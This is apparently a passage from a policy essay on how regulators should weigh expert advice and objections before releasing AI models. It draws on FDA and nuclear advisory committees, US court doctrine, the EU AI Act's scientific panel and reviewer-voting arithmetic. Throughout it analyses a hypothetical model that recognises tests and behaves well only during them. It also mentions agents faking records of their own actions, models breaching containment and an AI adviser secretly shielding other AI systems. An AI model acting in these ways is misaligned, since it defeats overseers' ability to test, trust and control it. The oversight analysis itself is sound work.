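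Advice that stands unless rebutted moves the burden of proof to the deciding body. The reviewers staged 20 break-ins and found only 12 in the logs. To overrule them, the body should have to run a better test, not just express confidence in the logs. This level of weight also suits a hearing officer's finding about the 40 missing runs, since the officer questioned the engineer and the deciding body has only a transcript. But a body with no laboratory may be unable to rebut advice that is wrong.

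Binding advice protects a decision from executives and politicians who want a different answer. It also effectively makes the advisers the decision-makers, and voters can't remove them. Binding advice is safest for a narrow question with a settled method, such as whether 30,000 runs without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate below the limit at 95% confidence.

Parts of a single report may need different amounts of weight. The fifth reviewer's report might contain a count of runs in which the model mentioned a test, an opinion that the remaining runs are too few, and a recommendation to refuse release. The deciding body should accept the count unless someone finds an error in it, and should answer the opinion in writing. It should be free to reject the recommendation, which depends partly on how much risk is acceptable.

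### What happens to the votes of FDA committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to follow its advisory committees' recommendations, but it usually does. These panels of outside experts, with some patient, consumer and industry representatives, discuss a product in public and usually vote on it.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the votes at 376 advisory committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 with the FDA's eventual decisions. According to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, 271 of the meetings concerned new products, 78 concerned new uses for existing products and 27 concerned safety measures. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee had recommended. Disagreement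 was more common when the committee was divided, but media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. They could compare a vote with an FDA action in 298 cases, and the two matched in 262 (88%). When the FDA and a committee disagreed about a new drug, the FDA was usually more lenient, which is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues had found.

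Different lengths of follow-up explain much of the contradiction. Zhang and colleagues stopped counting a year after each vote, while Daval and colleagues also checked each drug's status in November 2022. This makes a big difference to their figures for new drugs.

| | One year after the vote | By November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved after a favorable vote | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
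| Drugs not approved after an unfavorable vote | 58 of 66 | 40 of 60 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |

After one year, the FDA had been stricter than the experts in 73% of the disagreements, close to the earlier study's 75%. It later approved more drugs, some with favorable votes and some with unfavorable ones. Among drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favorable vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one. Many late approvals may have followed new evidence, so they don't all amount to overruling the experts.

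The FDA has sometimes acted against its advisers' votes. Advisers voted to delay approval of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until trial results came in, but the FDA approved both before then. It also approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against a nearly unanimous vote, which damaged the agency's reputation.

The FDA seldom asked a committee to review a drug again. Six drugs that had lost a first vote won a second one, and the FDA approved them all. It approved another 20 that had lost a vote and did not win a later one. An AI procedure should require the deciding body to send important new evidence to the reviewers who objected. Otherwise a developer could wait two years, submit tests those reviewers had never seen, and get approval.

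The 88% figure also overstates the committees' influence. By November 2022, 71% of the votes on new drugs had been favorable and the FDA had approved 78% of the drugs. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 62% of the time. Daval and colleagues add that the committees may have predicted the FDA's decisions, or the FDA may have organized meetings to favor the answer it wanted.

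The agency decides whether to hold those meetings, and the number fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021. A regulator that follows its advisers 88% of the time when it consults them may therefore still make most of its decisions without their advice.

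Temporary members, who join for particular meetings because of their expertise, also make up half the voters. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, compared them with permanent members at 88 meetings. The majority of temporary members differed from the FDA's decision 11 times, and in 9 of those cases it favored putting the drug on the market or keeping it there. The majority of permanent members differed from the decision 17 times and favored the drug in 10 of those cases. These numbers are too small to show that the choice of members changed any outcome, but they are a reason to publish who chose each adviser and why.

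### The reactor safeguards committee

Nuclear law gives the regulator less choice about whether to seek expert advice. Under the U.S. Code's *License applications* section, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards must review every application to build or operate a commercial reactor. Its report becomes part of the application's record, and the public can read any part that isn't classified. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page, the committee is independent of the commission's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members.

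The commissioners don't have to follow the report. But if the committee recommends that the NRC start writing a new safety rule, the commission must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it declines or postpones action, according to FindLaw's *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The NRC then publishes the recommendation and the reply. This deadline doesn't apply to the committee's reports on individual reactors.

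NRC staff also answer some of the committee's letters point by point, and in one reply they quoted the committee's conclusions and responded to each. Another exchange, over guidance for safety orders that followed the Fukushima accident, shows the limits of such answers. The staff responded to the committee's comments on August 15, 2012, and issued the guidance on August 30. In November the committee wrote that the response had satisfied it, with one exception. The staff replied again, but nuclear plants were already using the guidance.

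The committee's role is now shrinking. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to reduce the committee's functions to the legal minimum and focus its reviews on new or unusual issues. A bill from Rep. Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, would lower that minimum by requiring the committee to review applications only when the NRC asks. In September 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee sent the bill to the full House, according to her office's *Harshbarger's Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act Advances Through Energy and Commerce Committee* (2026).

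In *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, Harshbarger argues for the change on the grounds that the committee dates from 1957, when the government had few nuclear experts of its own, and the NRC now has many. Having the committee review every application could also delay the new designs that most need its attention. An AI regulator would soon have a similar problem if outside experts had to examine every weekly update.

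Opponents accept the narrower focus but want the committee to keep the power to raise issues itself. Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) reports that Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, said the committee had independently found a cooling weakness in NuScale's small reactor and a corrosion problem in Kairos Power's Hermes 2. Under the bill, the committee could still recommend that the NRC look into an issue, but the NRC would decide whether the committee reviewed the application.

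The opponents have the better argument. An agency has no reason to ask for advice about a problem it has overlooked, and political pressure can give it a reason to avoid asking. In the invented application, officials who wanted a quick approval could avoid a review by calling the next version of the model a routine update. A fair compromise would let the agency propose skipping a review and let the advisers refuse.

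### How courts treat an agency's expertise

Judges who review an agency's decision, like officials who receive expert advice, have to correct errors made by people who know the subject better than they do.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), the US Supreme Court considered a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that required licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment, although no permanent store existed. The commission admitted that this assumption was uncertain because, for example, water might get into the salt beds where it expected to bury the waste. An appeals court had struck down the rule because it stopped the boards from weighing that uncertainty when they licensed a plant.

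The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It noted that the commission had made the assumption for a limited purpose and had offset it with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in the same table. The commission was also making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science." When reviewing such scientific determinations, as opposed to "simple findings of fact," a court must generally be "at its most deferential." The Court left it to legislatures, the agencies they had empowered and the public to decide whether the country should rely on nuclear power. It thus treated technical findings, ordinary facts and value judgments differently, and a deciding body should do much the same.

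The commission earned this deference partly by disclosing its doubts. It described what could go wrong and explained why it thought the risk was too small to affect a license. The Court did not find that the prediction was correct. More than 40 years later, the United States still has no permanent storage site for the waste from its power reactors.

Elliott (2021) objects that no court has explained how "most deferential" review differs from ordinary review, which is already lenient. He thinks the Court didn't need the phrase to reach its result, and notes that three years earlier it had found the ordinary standard suitable for questions at the frontiers of science. If he is right, an AI agency can't expect judges to accept a weak explanation just because the science is new.

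#### What "arbitrary and capricious" means

Courts ordinarily review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which tells them to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious." In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court explained that a judge applying this test asks whether the agency's action was reasonable and reasonably explained, not whether the agency was right.

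An agency can still lose in court. In June 1983, the same month as the nuclear waste ruling, the Supreme Court ruled against car safety regulators in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The regulators had dropped a requirement for cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts because they doubted the belts would do much good. The Court found this arbitrary, since they had never considered requiring airbags alone.

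An agency that approved the invented model without mentioning test recognition would be open to a similar challenge, because it would have ignored an important part of the problem. If it had answered the fifth reviewer with evidence, a judge would probably uphold the approval, even if the judge found the reviewer more convincing. A duty to answer advisers therefore also makes it easier for courts to review the decision.

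*Seven County* shows how lenient the test can be. A federal board prepared an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages, then approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the report included too little about the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges should give an agency's choices about what to cover "substantial deference" as long as they are within a broad range of reasonable ones. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the decision clarified the old standards, changed them or created new ones.

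#### What *Loper Bright* changed

Under the doctrine set by the *Chevron* case in 1984, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was permissible, even when the judges would have read the law differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They can treat the agency's reading as useful guidance, especially if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it, but they can't follow it merely because the law is ambiguous.

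The decision left in place courts' deference to agencies on facts and policy. Congress can still give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." The court then decides how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency used it rationally.

This makes the drafting of an AI law more important. Suppose a statute forbids releasing a model that poses a "material" risk, and the agency decides that any risk above one in a million is material. If Congress told the agency to define the word, a court would review that threshold leniently. If Congress did not, a judge could decide that "material" means something else, and would give weight to the agency's expertise only as far as it was persuasive. In both cases, the court would defer to the agency's estimate of how likely the harm was, if the estimate was reasonable.

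Lawyers still disagree about where law ends and technical judgment begins. Bolinder (2026), who helped write the winning side's briefs in *Loper Bright*, warns in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* that judges may either replace the agency's policy choices with their own or start deferring too early in the case. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, argues in *SCOTUS's GVR in American Gas* that the deference in the nuclear waste case is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*, especially where Congress hasn't expressly delegated the question.

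The Supreme Court had a chance in June 2026 to address how courts should treat mixed questions of law and fact. Gas associations complained that an appeals court had deferred to the Energy Department's reading of a law on the efficiency of furnaces and water heaters. Mann (2026) reports that the Court sent the case back because the government had since changed its position on the law. An AI agency therefore can't be sure how a court would treat a mixed question such as whether a particular model's risk is material.

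### What agreement between experts is worth

A deciding body also needs to know how much one objection should change its mind. Suppose that 5% of applications are unsafe, and that a reviewer objects to 80% of the unsafe ones and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 applications, the reviewer would object to 40 of the 50 unsafe ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. Of the 135 applications with an objection, 40 are unsafe, so an objection raises the probability that an application is unsafe from 5% to about 30%.

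Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates examines those 135 applications independently. On average, this reviewer objects to 32 of the 40 unsafe ones and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. An application that both reviewers object to is therefore unsafe with probability 32/41.5, or about 77%.

The calculation is simpler with odds. At the start, the odds that a model is unsafe are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. An objection is eight times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one (0.8/0.1), so each independent objection multiplies the odds by eight:

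1 : 19 → 8 : 19 → 64 : 19

If the second reviewer just repeats the first, the second objection follows the first whether or not the model is safe, so the probability stays at 30%.

| What the reviewers report | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| One objection | 30% |
| Two independent objections | 77% |
| Two objections, where the second reviewer copies the first half the time | 41% |
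| Two objections, where the second reviewer always copies the first | 30% |
| One objection, and one independent reviewer who finds no problem | 9% |
| One objection, and four independent reviewers who find no problem | 0.1% |

Even partial copying removes most of the value of a second opinion. If the second reviewer copies the first half the time, the probability is 41%, much closer to the result for one objection than for two independent ones.

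The last row, in which four reviewers' acceptance of the model seems to outweigh the fifth's objection, applies only if all four separately investigated whether the model recognizes tests. If they relied on one analysis by the developer, they count as a single reviewer, and the probability of danger is about 9%. If they never looked into the question, their approval is not evidence about it, and the probability is still about 30%.

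This difference could decide the application. If one break-in in 10,000 spreads, blocking the invented model is cheaper than releasing it when the probability of danger is above about 24%, by the earlier calculation. The model should then stay blocked at 30% and go ahead at 9%. If one break-in in 1,000 spreads, the threshold falls to about 3%, and the model should stay blocked at both probabilities.

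The weight of an objection also depends on how readily the reviewer objects. If the reviewer objects to 30% of safe models instead of 10%, one objection raises the probability of danger only to about 12%. The FDA studies can't provide these error rates, because they record whether the agency and its advisers agreed, not which was right. A deciding body could estimate the rates by occasionally giving reviewers a safety case with a planted flaw and counting how many notice it. It would also need to give them sound cases to measure how often they raise false alarms.

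Before counting two opinions as two, a deciding body should ask the reviewers:

- Did you write down your conclusion before seeing anyone else's?
- Which data did you use, and who collected them?
- Who chose you, who paid you, and do you hope for more work from them?
- Did you use the same tests, software or AI models as another reviewer?
- Which steps of the safety case did you examine yourself?

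Reviewers who share data can all miss the same danger, such as a break-in through a backup link that the logs omit. Reviewers who share methods can also make the same error, for example by counting failures with the same faulty program. The deciding body should count their opinions as one, or pay one of them to repeat the work with different data or tools.

Reviewers who depend on the developer for funding have a reason to stay silent, so their approval is weaker evidence than it looks. An objection from one of them deserves more weight, because the reviewer risks losing future work by raising it.

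### AI systems as advisers

A deciding body could also consult an AI system, which can read far more test records than five people can. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes a "deference" argument that a developer could make, in which credible AI advisers state that a separate group of AI systems won't cause a catastrophe while in use, and the people in charge accept that judgment. This argument may become attractive if people find it too difficult to make very powerful systems safe. In 2023 OpenAI was already planning to build AI systems that could take over safety research from humans, which would mean deferring to them more and more.

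The argument requires AI advisers whose judgments are at least as reliable as those of the human decision-makers. The advisers must be as competent and well informed as those humans, and the developer must also show that they are trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues expect competence to be easy to check by watching the advisers work. They would look for expertise in machine learning and AI safety, good judgment, and good calibration, meaning that events an adviser rates as 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

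That is too optimistic for the assurances that matter most. To show with 95% confidence that an adviser is wrong at most once in every 1,000 times it calls a system safe, the developer would need about 3,000 such cases with known outcomes and no mistakes. The developer might have such a record for software faults, but it can't have one for catastrophes that have never happened. Relying on the adviser about those would mean assuming that its good calibration on ordinary questions carries over to very different ones.

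Trustworthiness is harder still, and it matters more as advisers improve. Suppose 5% of applications are unsafe, and an honest AI adviser would object to 99% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones. A model that the honest adviser accepts has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being unsafe. If there is a 10% chance that the adviser is secretly protecting other AI systems and never objects, the risk rises to about 1 in 170, roughly eleven times as high, and almost all of it comes from possible dishonesty. For a reviewer with the error rates used above, the same suspicion would raise the risk only from 1.2% to 1.6%.

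A good record in tests can't rule out dishonesty if the adviser recognizes the tests. An AI system's account of its work isn't enough either, since agents in OpenAI's July experiment faked records of their own actions. Clymer and colleagues therefore require a separate argument that the advisers are trustworthy, or one based on their incentives.

Consulting more AI advisers helps only if they fail independently. Five copies of one model are little better than one copy. Models from different companies are better, but they may have learned from much of the same text and could miss the same problems. An adviser from the company that built the model under review is the least independent choice, because the same training flaw could affect both.

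For now, a deciding body should give more weight to an AI adviser's objections than to its assurances. If the adviser points to a backup link that the logs don't cover, an engineer can check the network whether or not anyone trusts the adviser, so the developer should have to answer the objection in writing. An assurance that the model is safe gives the engineer nothing comparable to check. The deciding body should be free to ignore such an assurance and should never let it cancel a human reviewer's objection.

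## Deciding what counts as an objection and how many it takes to block

An objection is a formal act that stops an approval or forces a further decision. Unlike critical advice, it takes effect even if the deciding body isn't persuaded. Suppose the fifth reviewer of the invented application writes that the model can tell tests from real work. If the reviewer can only advise, the deciding body may have to reply, but it can still approve the release the same afternoon. If the reviewer has a right to object and uses it, the release has to wait.

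If anyone can stop any release, few models will reach customers, but if objectors must first prove danger, a right to object will be useless in the cases where it matters.

### Who may object, on what grounds and by when

The people who first notice a danger often aren't official reviewers. In the invented application, they could be the developer's engineers, a customer's security staff or the owner of a computer that the model entered. Letting each of them stop the release would go too far, because among thousands of people somebody will nearly always object. A deciding body could let the five reviewers stop a release and let everyone else send evidence, which any reviewer could use as the basis for an objection.

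The European Union gives outsiders rights of this weaker kind. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Engineers, contractors and others who work with a developer can report it anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain that its developer has broken the AI Act. Members of the public have a complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. So if such a model broke into someone's computer, the owner couldn't use the tool to complain that the developer had assessed the risk badly.

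An objection should name the step of the safety case that fails and explain why, for example that none of the test networks had a backup link. Concealed evidence, such as the 40 missing runs, should also count. A complaint that the limit of one break-in per 10,000 tasks is too lenient should not count, because the public authority has already made that value judgment. Reviewers who could reopen it in every case would in effect set the standard themselves.

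An objector should only have to give a specific reason for doubt, which the developer then has to remove. Requiring the objector to prove that the model is dangerous would reverse the burden of proof, as happened to the engineers before the Challenger launch. The fifth reviewer could submit the runs in which the model still wrote that it might be in a test, and state what result would answer the objection, such as the same behavior across 500 closely monitored tasks on real networks.

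A deadline of, say, 14 days keeps objections from arriving just before release. The period should start only when the reviewers have the complete record, or the developer could use up the time by sending files late. After the deadline, an objector would need new evidence.

The procedure also has to specify whether a valid objection stops the deployment until someone resolves it or only forces a decision while the deployment continues. A licensed verifier's 72-hour referral under the FRONTIER Act only forces a decision, since the model stays in use while the Secretary of Commerce considers the danger.

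### Automatic triggers and judgment triggers

The public authority can decide in advance that a certain test result blocks a release automatically, without anyone having to object. For the invented application, suppose that three or more break-ins in 20,000 runs block the release. A model that breaks in at half the allowed rate would average one break-in in those runs and be blocked about 8% of the time. A model at five times the allowed rate would average ten and be blocked 99.7% of the time. Under this rule, reviewers don't have to risk a contract by speaking up, and officials can't argue the number down.

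The AI Act uses an automatic trigger to decide which models get closer supervision. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Anyone with the training records can check that figure, but it measures the computing used in training, not what the model does.

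An automatic trigger responds only to what the test measures. Suppose the model at five times the limit recognizes nine out of ten test runs as tests and behaves well in all of those. It then averages one recorded break-in in 20,000 runs, the same as the safe model, and triggers the block only 8% of the time. A reviewer who reads the model's written reasoning might notice the problem even though no measurement has crossed its threshold.

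That reviewer's objection is a judgment trigger. It can catch a broken argument that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but it depends on the reviewer's skill and courage, and another reviewer might reasonably disagree. A procedure should therefore have both kinds of trigger. If a result crosses the line, the release stays blocked while someone other than the developer checks whether the result is real. Reviewers can still object when no result crosses the line.

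### How many of the five reviewers should it take?

Take the error rates used for reviewers in the previous section, where each one objects to 80% of unsafe applications and 10% of safe ones, and suppose that all five decide independently. If p is the chance that one reviewer objects, the chance of exactly j objections is

C(5, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(5 − j)

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from five. When one objection is enough to block, an unsafe application gets through only if all five miss the danger, which happens 0.2^5 = 0.03% of the time. A safe one gets through only if nobody raises a false alarm, which happens 0.9^5 = 59% of the time. The table gives the results for every possible rule, with 1,000 applications of which 5% are unsafe.

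| Objections needed to block | Unsafe applications stopped | Safe applications blocked | Unsafe models released (of 50) | Safe models blocked (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 41% | 0.02 | 389 |
| Two | 99.3% | 8.1% | 0.34 | 77 |
| Three | 94.2% | 0.9% | 2.9 | 8 |
| Four | 73.7% | 0.05% | 13.1 | 0.4 |
| Five | 32.8% | 0.001% | 33.6 | 0.01 |

The best rule depends on how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong block. Let R be the cost of releasing an unsafe model and B the cost of blocking a safe one. The rules "one objection blocks" and "two objections block" give different results only for applications with exactly one objection. Out of 1,000 applications, about 0.32 unsafe ones and 311.7 safe ones fall into that group. Blocking them is worthwhile if

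0.32 × R > 311.7 × B

which means that R must be more than about 970 times B. The same comparison for applications with exactly two objections involves 2.56 unsafe and 69.3 safe ones, so blocking those is worthwhile if R is more than about 27 times B. With exactly three objections there are 10.2 unsafe and 7.7 safe ones, and blocking pays if R is more than three quarters of B. One objection should therefore block when the ratio is above 970, two when it is between 27 and 970, and three when it is lower, unless a wrong block is actually the worse mistake.

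On the earlier figures for the invented application, a wrong block costs $30 million a year. If one break-in in 10,000 spreads, a wrong release costs $95 million, about three times as much, so blocking should take three objections. If one in 1,000 spreads, a wrong release costs $995 million, about 33 times as much, and two objections should be enough. A single objection should be enough only if a wrong release would cost about $29 billion or more. A model that might help someone start a pandemic could meet that condition, but the one in this application probably doesn't.

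The thresholds also depend on how common unsafe applications are. If only 1% are unsafe, the two boundaries rise to about 5,100 and 140, and blocking on exactly three objections is worthwhile only when the ratio is above about 3.9. Blocking the invented application would then take three objections if one break-in in 1,000 spreads, and four if one in 10,000 does. Nobody knows what share of applications for AI models are unsafe, and that share may change as models become more capable.

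#### Using one objection to force a decision

A single objection can still be worth acting on if the action is cheap. Suppose it leads only to a ten-day investigation, which always finds the danger if there is one. Ten days' delay costs customers about $0.8 million, so delaying the 312 safe models with exactly one objection costs about $256 million. Catching 0.32 unsafe models saves an average of $318 million if one break-in in 1,000 spreads, but only $30 million if one in 10,000 does.

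Where break-ins spread easily, then, one objection in the hypothetical application should start the investigation, and two should block the release until the developer has repaired the safety case. If the investigation missed half of the dangers, it would no longer be worth the delay under the values assumed here.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the five reviewers err independently, which is unlikely if they all study the developer's test records. Suppose each still misses 20% of unsafe models, but half of those misses come from a flaw in the records that misleads all five. Five of the 50 unsafe models then get no objections. The one-objection rule stops 90.0% of unsafe applications instead of 99.97%, and the three-objection rule stops 89.0%.

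Requiring fewer objections to block a release now achieves very little. Blocking on one objection is justified only if a wrong release is about 10,200 times as bad as a wrong block, and blocking on two only if it is about 142 times as bad. With the invented model's ratio of 33, the best rule changes from two objections to three. Giving one reviewer different test data would be far more useful, because no voting rule can stop a model that nobody objects to.

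Reviewers can share false alarms too. If half of each reviewer's false alarms come from the same faulty software, all five will object to 5% of safe models. Requiring three objections then blocks 5.1% of safe models, about six times the figure in the table.

The rule can also change how reviewers behave. Reviewers may hesitate to object if they know that a single objection will stop a valuable product, and may object on slight grounds if they know that it takes three and the others can decide. A body that changes the rule should therefore measure its reviewers' error rates again.

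### The EU's qualified alert

In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can formally warn the AI Office about a general-purpose model. This objection, which the AI Act calls a "qualified alert", requires a decision but does not stop the deployment.

According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, the panel has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. Every member state is supposed to have at least one national on it. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) criticized these quotas, which member states had pressed for, and argued for choosing people who have tested advanced models themselves. This matters for voting because members who can't judge the evidence have to abstain or follow those who can.

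The panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons, but the panel doesn't have to prove its suspicion.

#### The vote and the two-week deadline

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets panel members start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but requires a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60, to send it. If 30 voted in favor and the other 30 didn't vote, the alert would fail. The panel's rules can provide for a silence procedure, in which a member who doesn't reply normally counts as agreeing, so absences would help the alert pass.

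Getting evidence from a developer takes less support. A member whom the Commission has put in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to request information if a third of the panel, or 20 members, supports it. The Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate, but it must give reasons.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to start using its powers or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the answer arrives, which can push back the deadline. The regulation doesn't require the office to give reasons for closing an alert and specifies no consequence for missing the deadline, and in either case the model stays on the market.

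The Commission justifies requiring a majority for an alert by citing its possible effects on a developer. But an alert only obliges officials to look at the evidence and decide. By the earlier reasoning, an objection that forces a decision should need fewer votes than one that blocks a release. Twenty votes, the threshold for information requests, would be more sensible.

#### What the Commission can do to a model

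After an alert, the AI Office can demand documents, test the model and require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also designate the model as posing a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

If that isn't enough, the Commission can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a softer route, in which the developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue and the Commission makes them legally binding. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

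These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail. It may therefore not use its strongest powers until long after an alert.

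The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act on July 27, 2026, but left this system in place. It mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, says the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. In November, the Commission still listed alerts about systemic risks among the panel's tasks.

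The Act is less useful before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think it doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the panel might not be able to rely on the Act until the invented model had broken into someone's computer or the developer had put it on sale.

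#### Whether the panel has sent one

The panel appears not to have sent any alerts so far. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on November 25, 2026, describes the panel's work since October and mentions no alerts.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers a year later. But it didn't appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

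The panel has had influence by other means. On October 9 it held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that information requests always come first and investigations could follow.

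That is a reason to give the panel information from sources other than developers, since it can't object to an incident it hasn't heard of. Similarly, an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) calls for the EU to be able to check what developers declare about their models, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

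### Deadlock over genetically modified crops

A vote can also end with neither side winning, as EU votes on genetically modified crops usually do. After a company applies for approval, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the product. If the authority finds it safe, the Commission normally drafts an approval and puts it to a committee of officials from the member states. Approval needs a qualified majority, which now means at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Rejection needs the same majority. If neither side gets it, an appeal committee votes under the same rules, and if that vote is inconclusive too, the Commission decides.

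An abstention counts toward neither majority, so four or more countries with over 35% of the population can prevent both approval and rejection by abstaining.

In February 2014, EU ministers considered a GM maize called 1507. An American seed company had applied in 2001 to grow it in Europe, and the EU's food safety authority had supported it. Each country then had a fixed number of votes, and ministers needed 260 of the 352 either to approve the maize or to reject it.

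| Position | Countries | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Against | 19 | 210 |
| For | 5 | 77 |
| Abstaining | 4 | 65 |

Nearly four times as many governments opposed the maize as supported it, but the opponents were 50 votes short of rejecting it. If the four governments that abstained, including Germany, had joined them, they would have had 275 votes, enough to reject it.

The decision went back to the Commission, which an EU court had already criticized in 2013 for delaying the application. The Commission still didn't approve the maize, and another committee vote in March 2017 was also inconclusive. It has been more willing to approve imports of GM food and animal feed. On April 24, 2015, it authorized 17 such products, all after inconclusive votes.

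The arrangement lets governments avoid responsibility, because a minister can abstain, let the Commission approve an unpopular product and then blame Brussels. In 2017 the Commission proposed to count only votes for and against in the appeal committee and to publish how each government voted, but the proposal stalled. Under that counting rule, the 2014 vote would have been a rejection, because the opponents had about 68% of the population of the countries that voted for or against.

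Many governments objected to GM farming because of its effects on the landscape, small farms or neighboring organic crops, not because they disputed the safety finding. But under the procedure they had to vote on a product that scientists had found safe. In 2015 the EU changed the law so that countries could ban cultivation on such grounds themselves, and by October of that year 17 of them had opted out for their whole territory. The change separated the value judgment from the technical finding.

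Local bans would work less well for AI than for crops. A country can keep a crop out of its fields, but copies of the invented model running elsewhere could still break into the computers of a country that had banned it. Somebody has to make one decision for everyone about dangers that cross borders.

#### What to do when nobody wins

Deadlock is evidence about safety. Suppose the five reviewers decide the invented application by vote, with four votes needed to approve it and four objections needed to block it. Two or three objections then produce a deadlock. Out of 1,000 applications, 12.8 unsafe and 77 safe ones deadlock, so about 14% of deadlocked applications are unsafe, compared with 5% of all applications.

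Releasing deadlocked models by default lets 12.8 unsafe ones reach customers, while blocking them keeps 77 safe ones from customers. Blocking is therefore the better default when a wrong release does more than six times as much harm as a wrong block. In the invented application, that is true if one break-in in 1,000 spreads, but not if one in 10,000 does. As with legislative disapproval, whoever writes the rule decides many cases in advance by choosing the default.

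The EU hands a deadlock to another body, which works only if that body has to decide. The Commission's delay over the maize left the applicant without an answer for more than 15 years. An AI procedure could give the final body 30 days to decide and require it to publish its reasons. If it missed that deadline, a default fixed in advance would apply.

### Objections for delay and silence under pressure

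A rival company might object to the invented model just to keep it off the market. Suppose each objection stops the release for 14 days and the rival has ten objections. If it files them one after another, the delay lasts 140 days and costs customers about $11.5 million. If everyone has to file by the same deadline and the deciding body hears the objections together, the delay lasts 14 days and costs customers about $1.2 million.

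Objectors should also have to disclose who pays them. A referee could dismiss objections that name no step in the safety case or repeat an objection that somebody has already answered. A penalty should require proof that the objector lied, not just that the objection was wrong, because even the competent reviewers in the example object to 10% of safe models.

Withheld objections are harder to detect than delays, and they may do more harm. Reviewers can lose future work by objecting, and engineers can lose their jobs. Suppose this pressure makes each of the five reviewers withhold half of their objections, so that each objects to only 40% of unsafe models.

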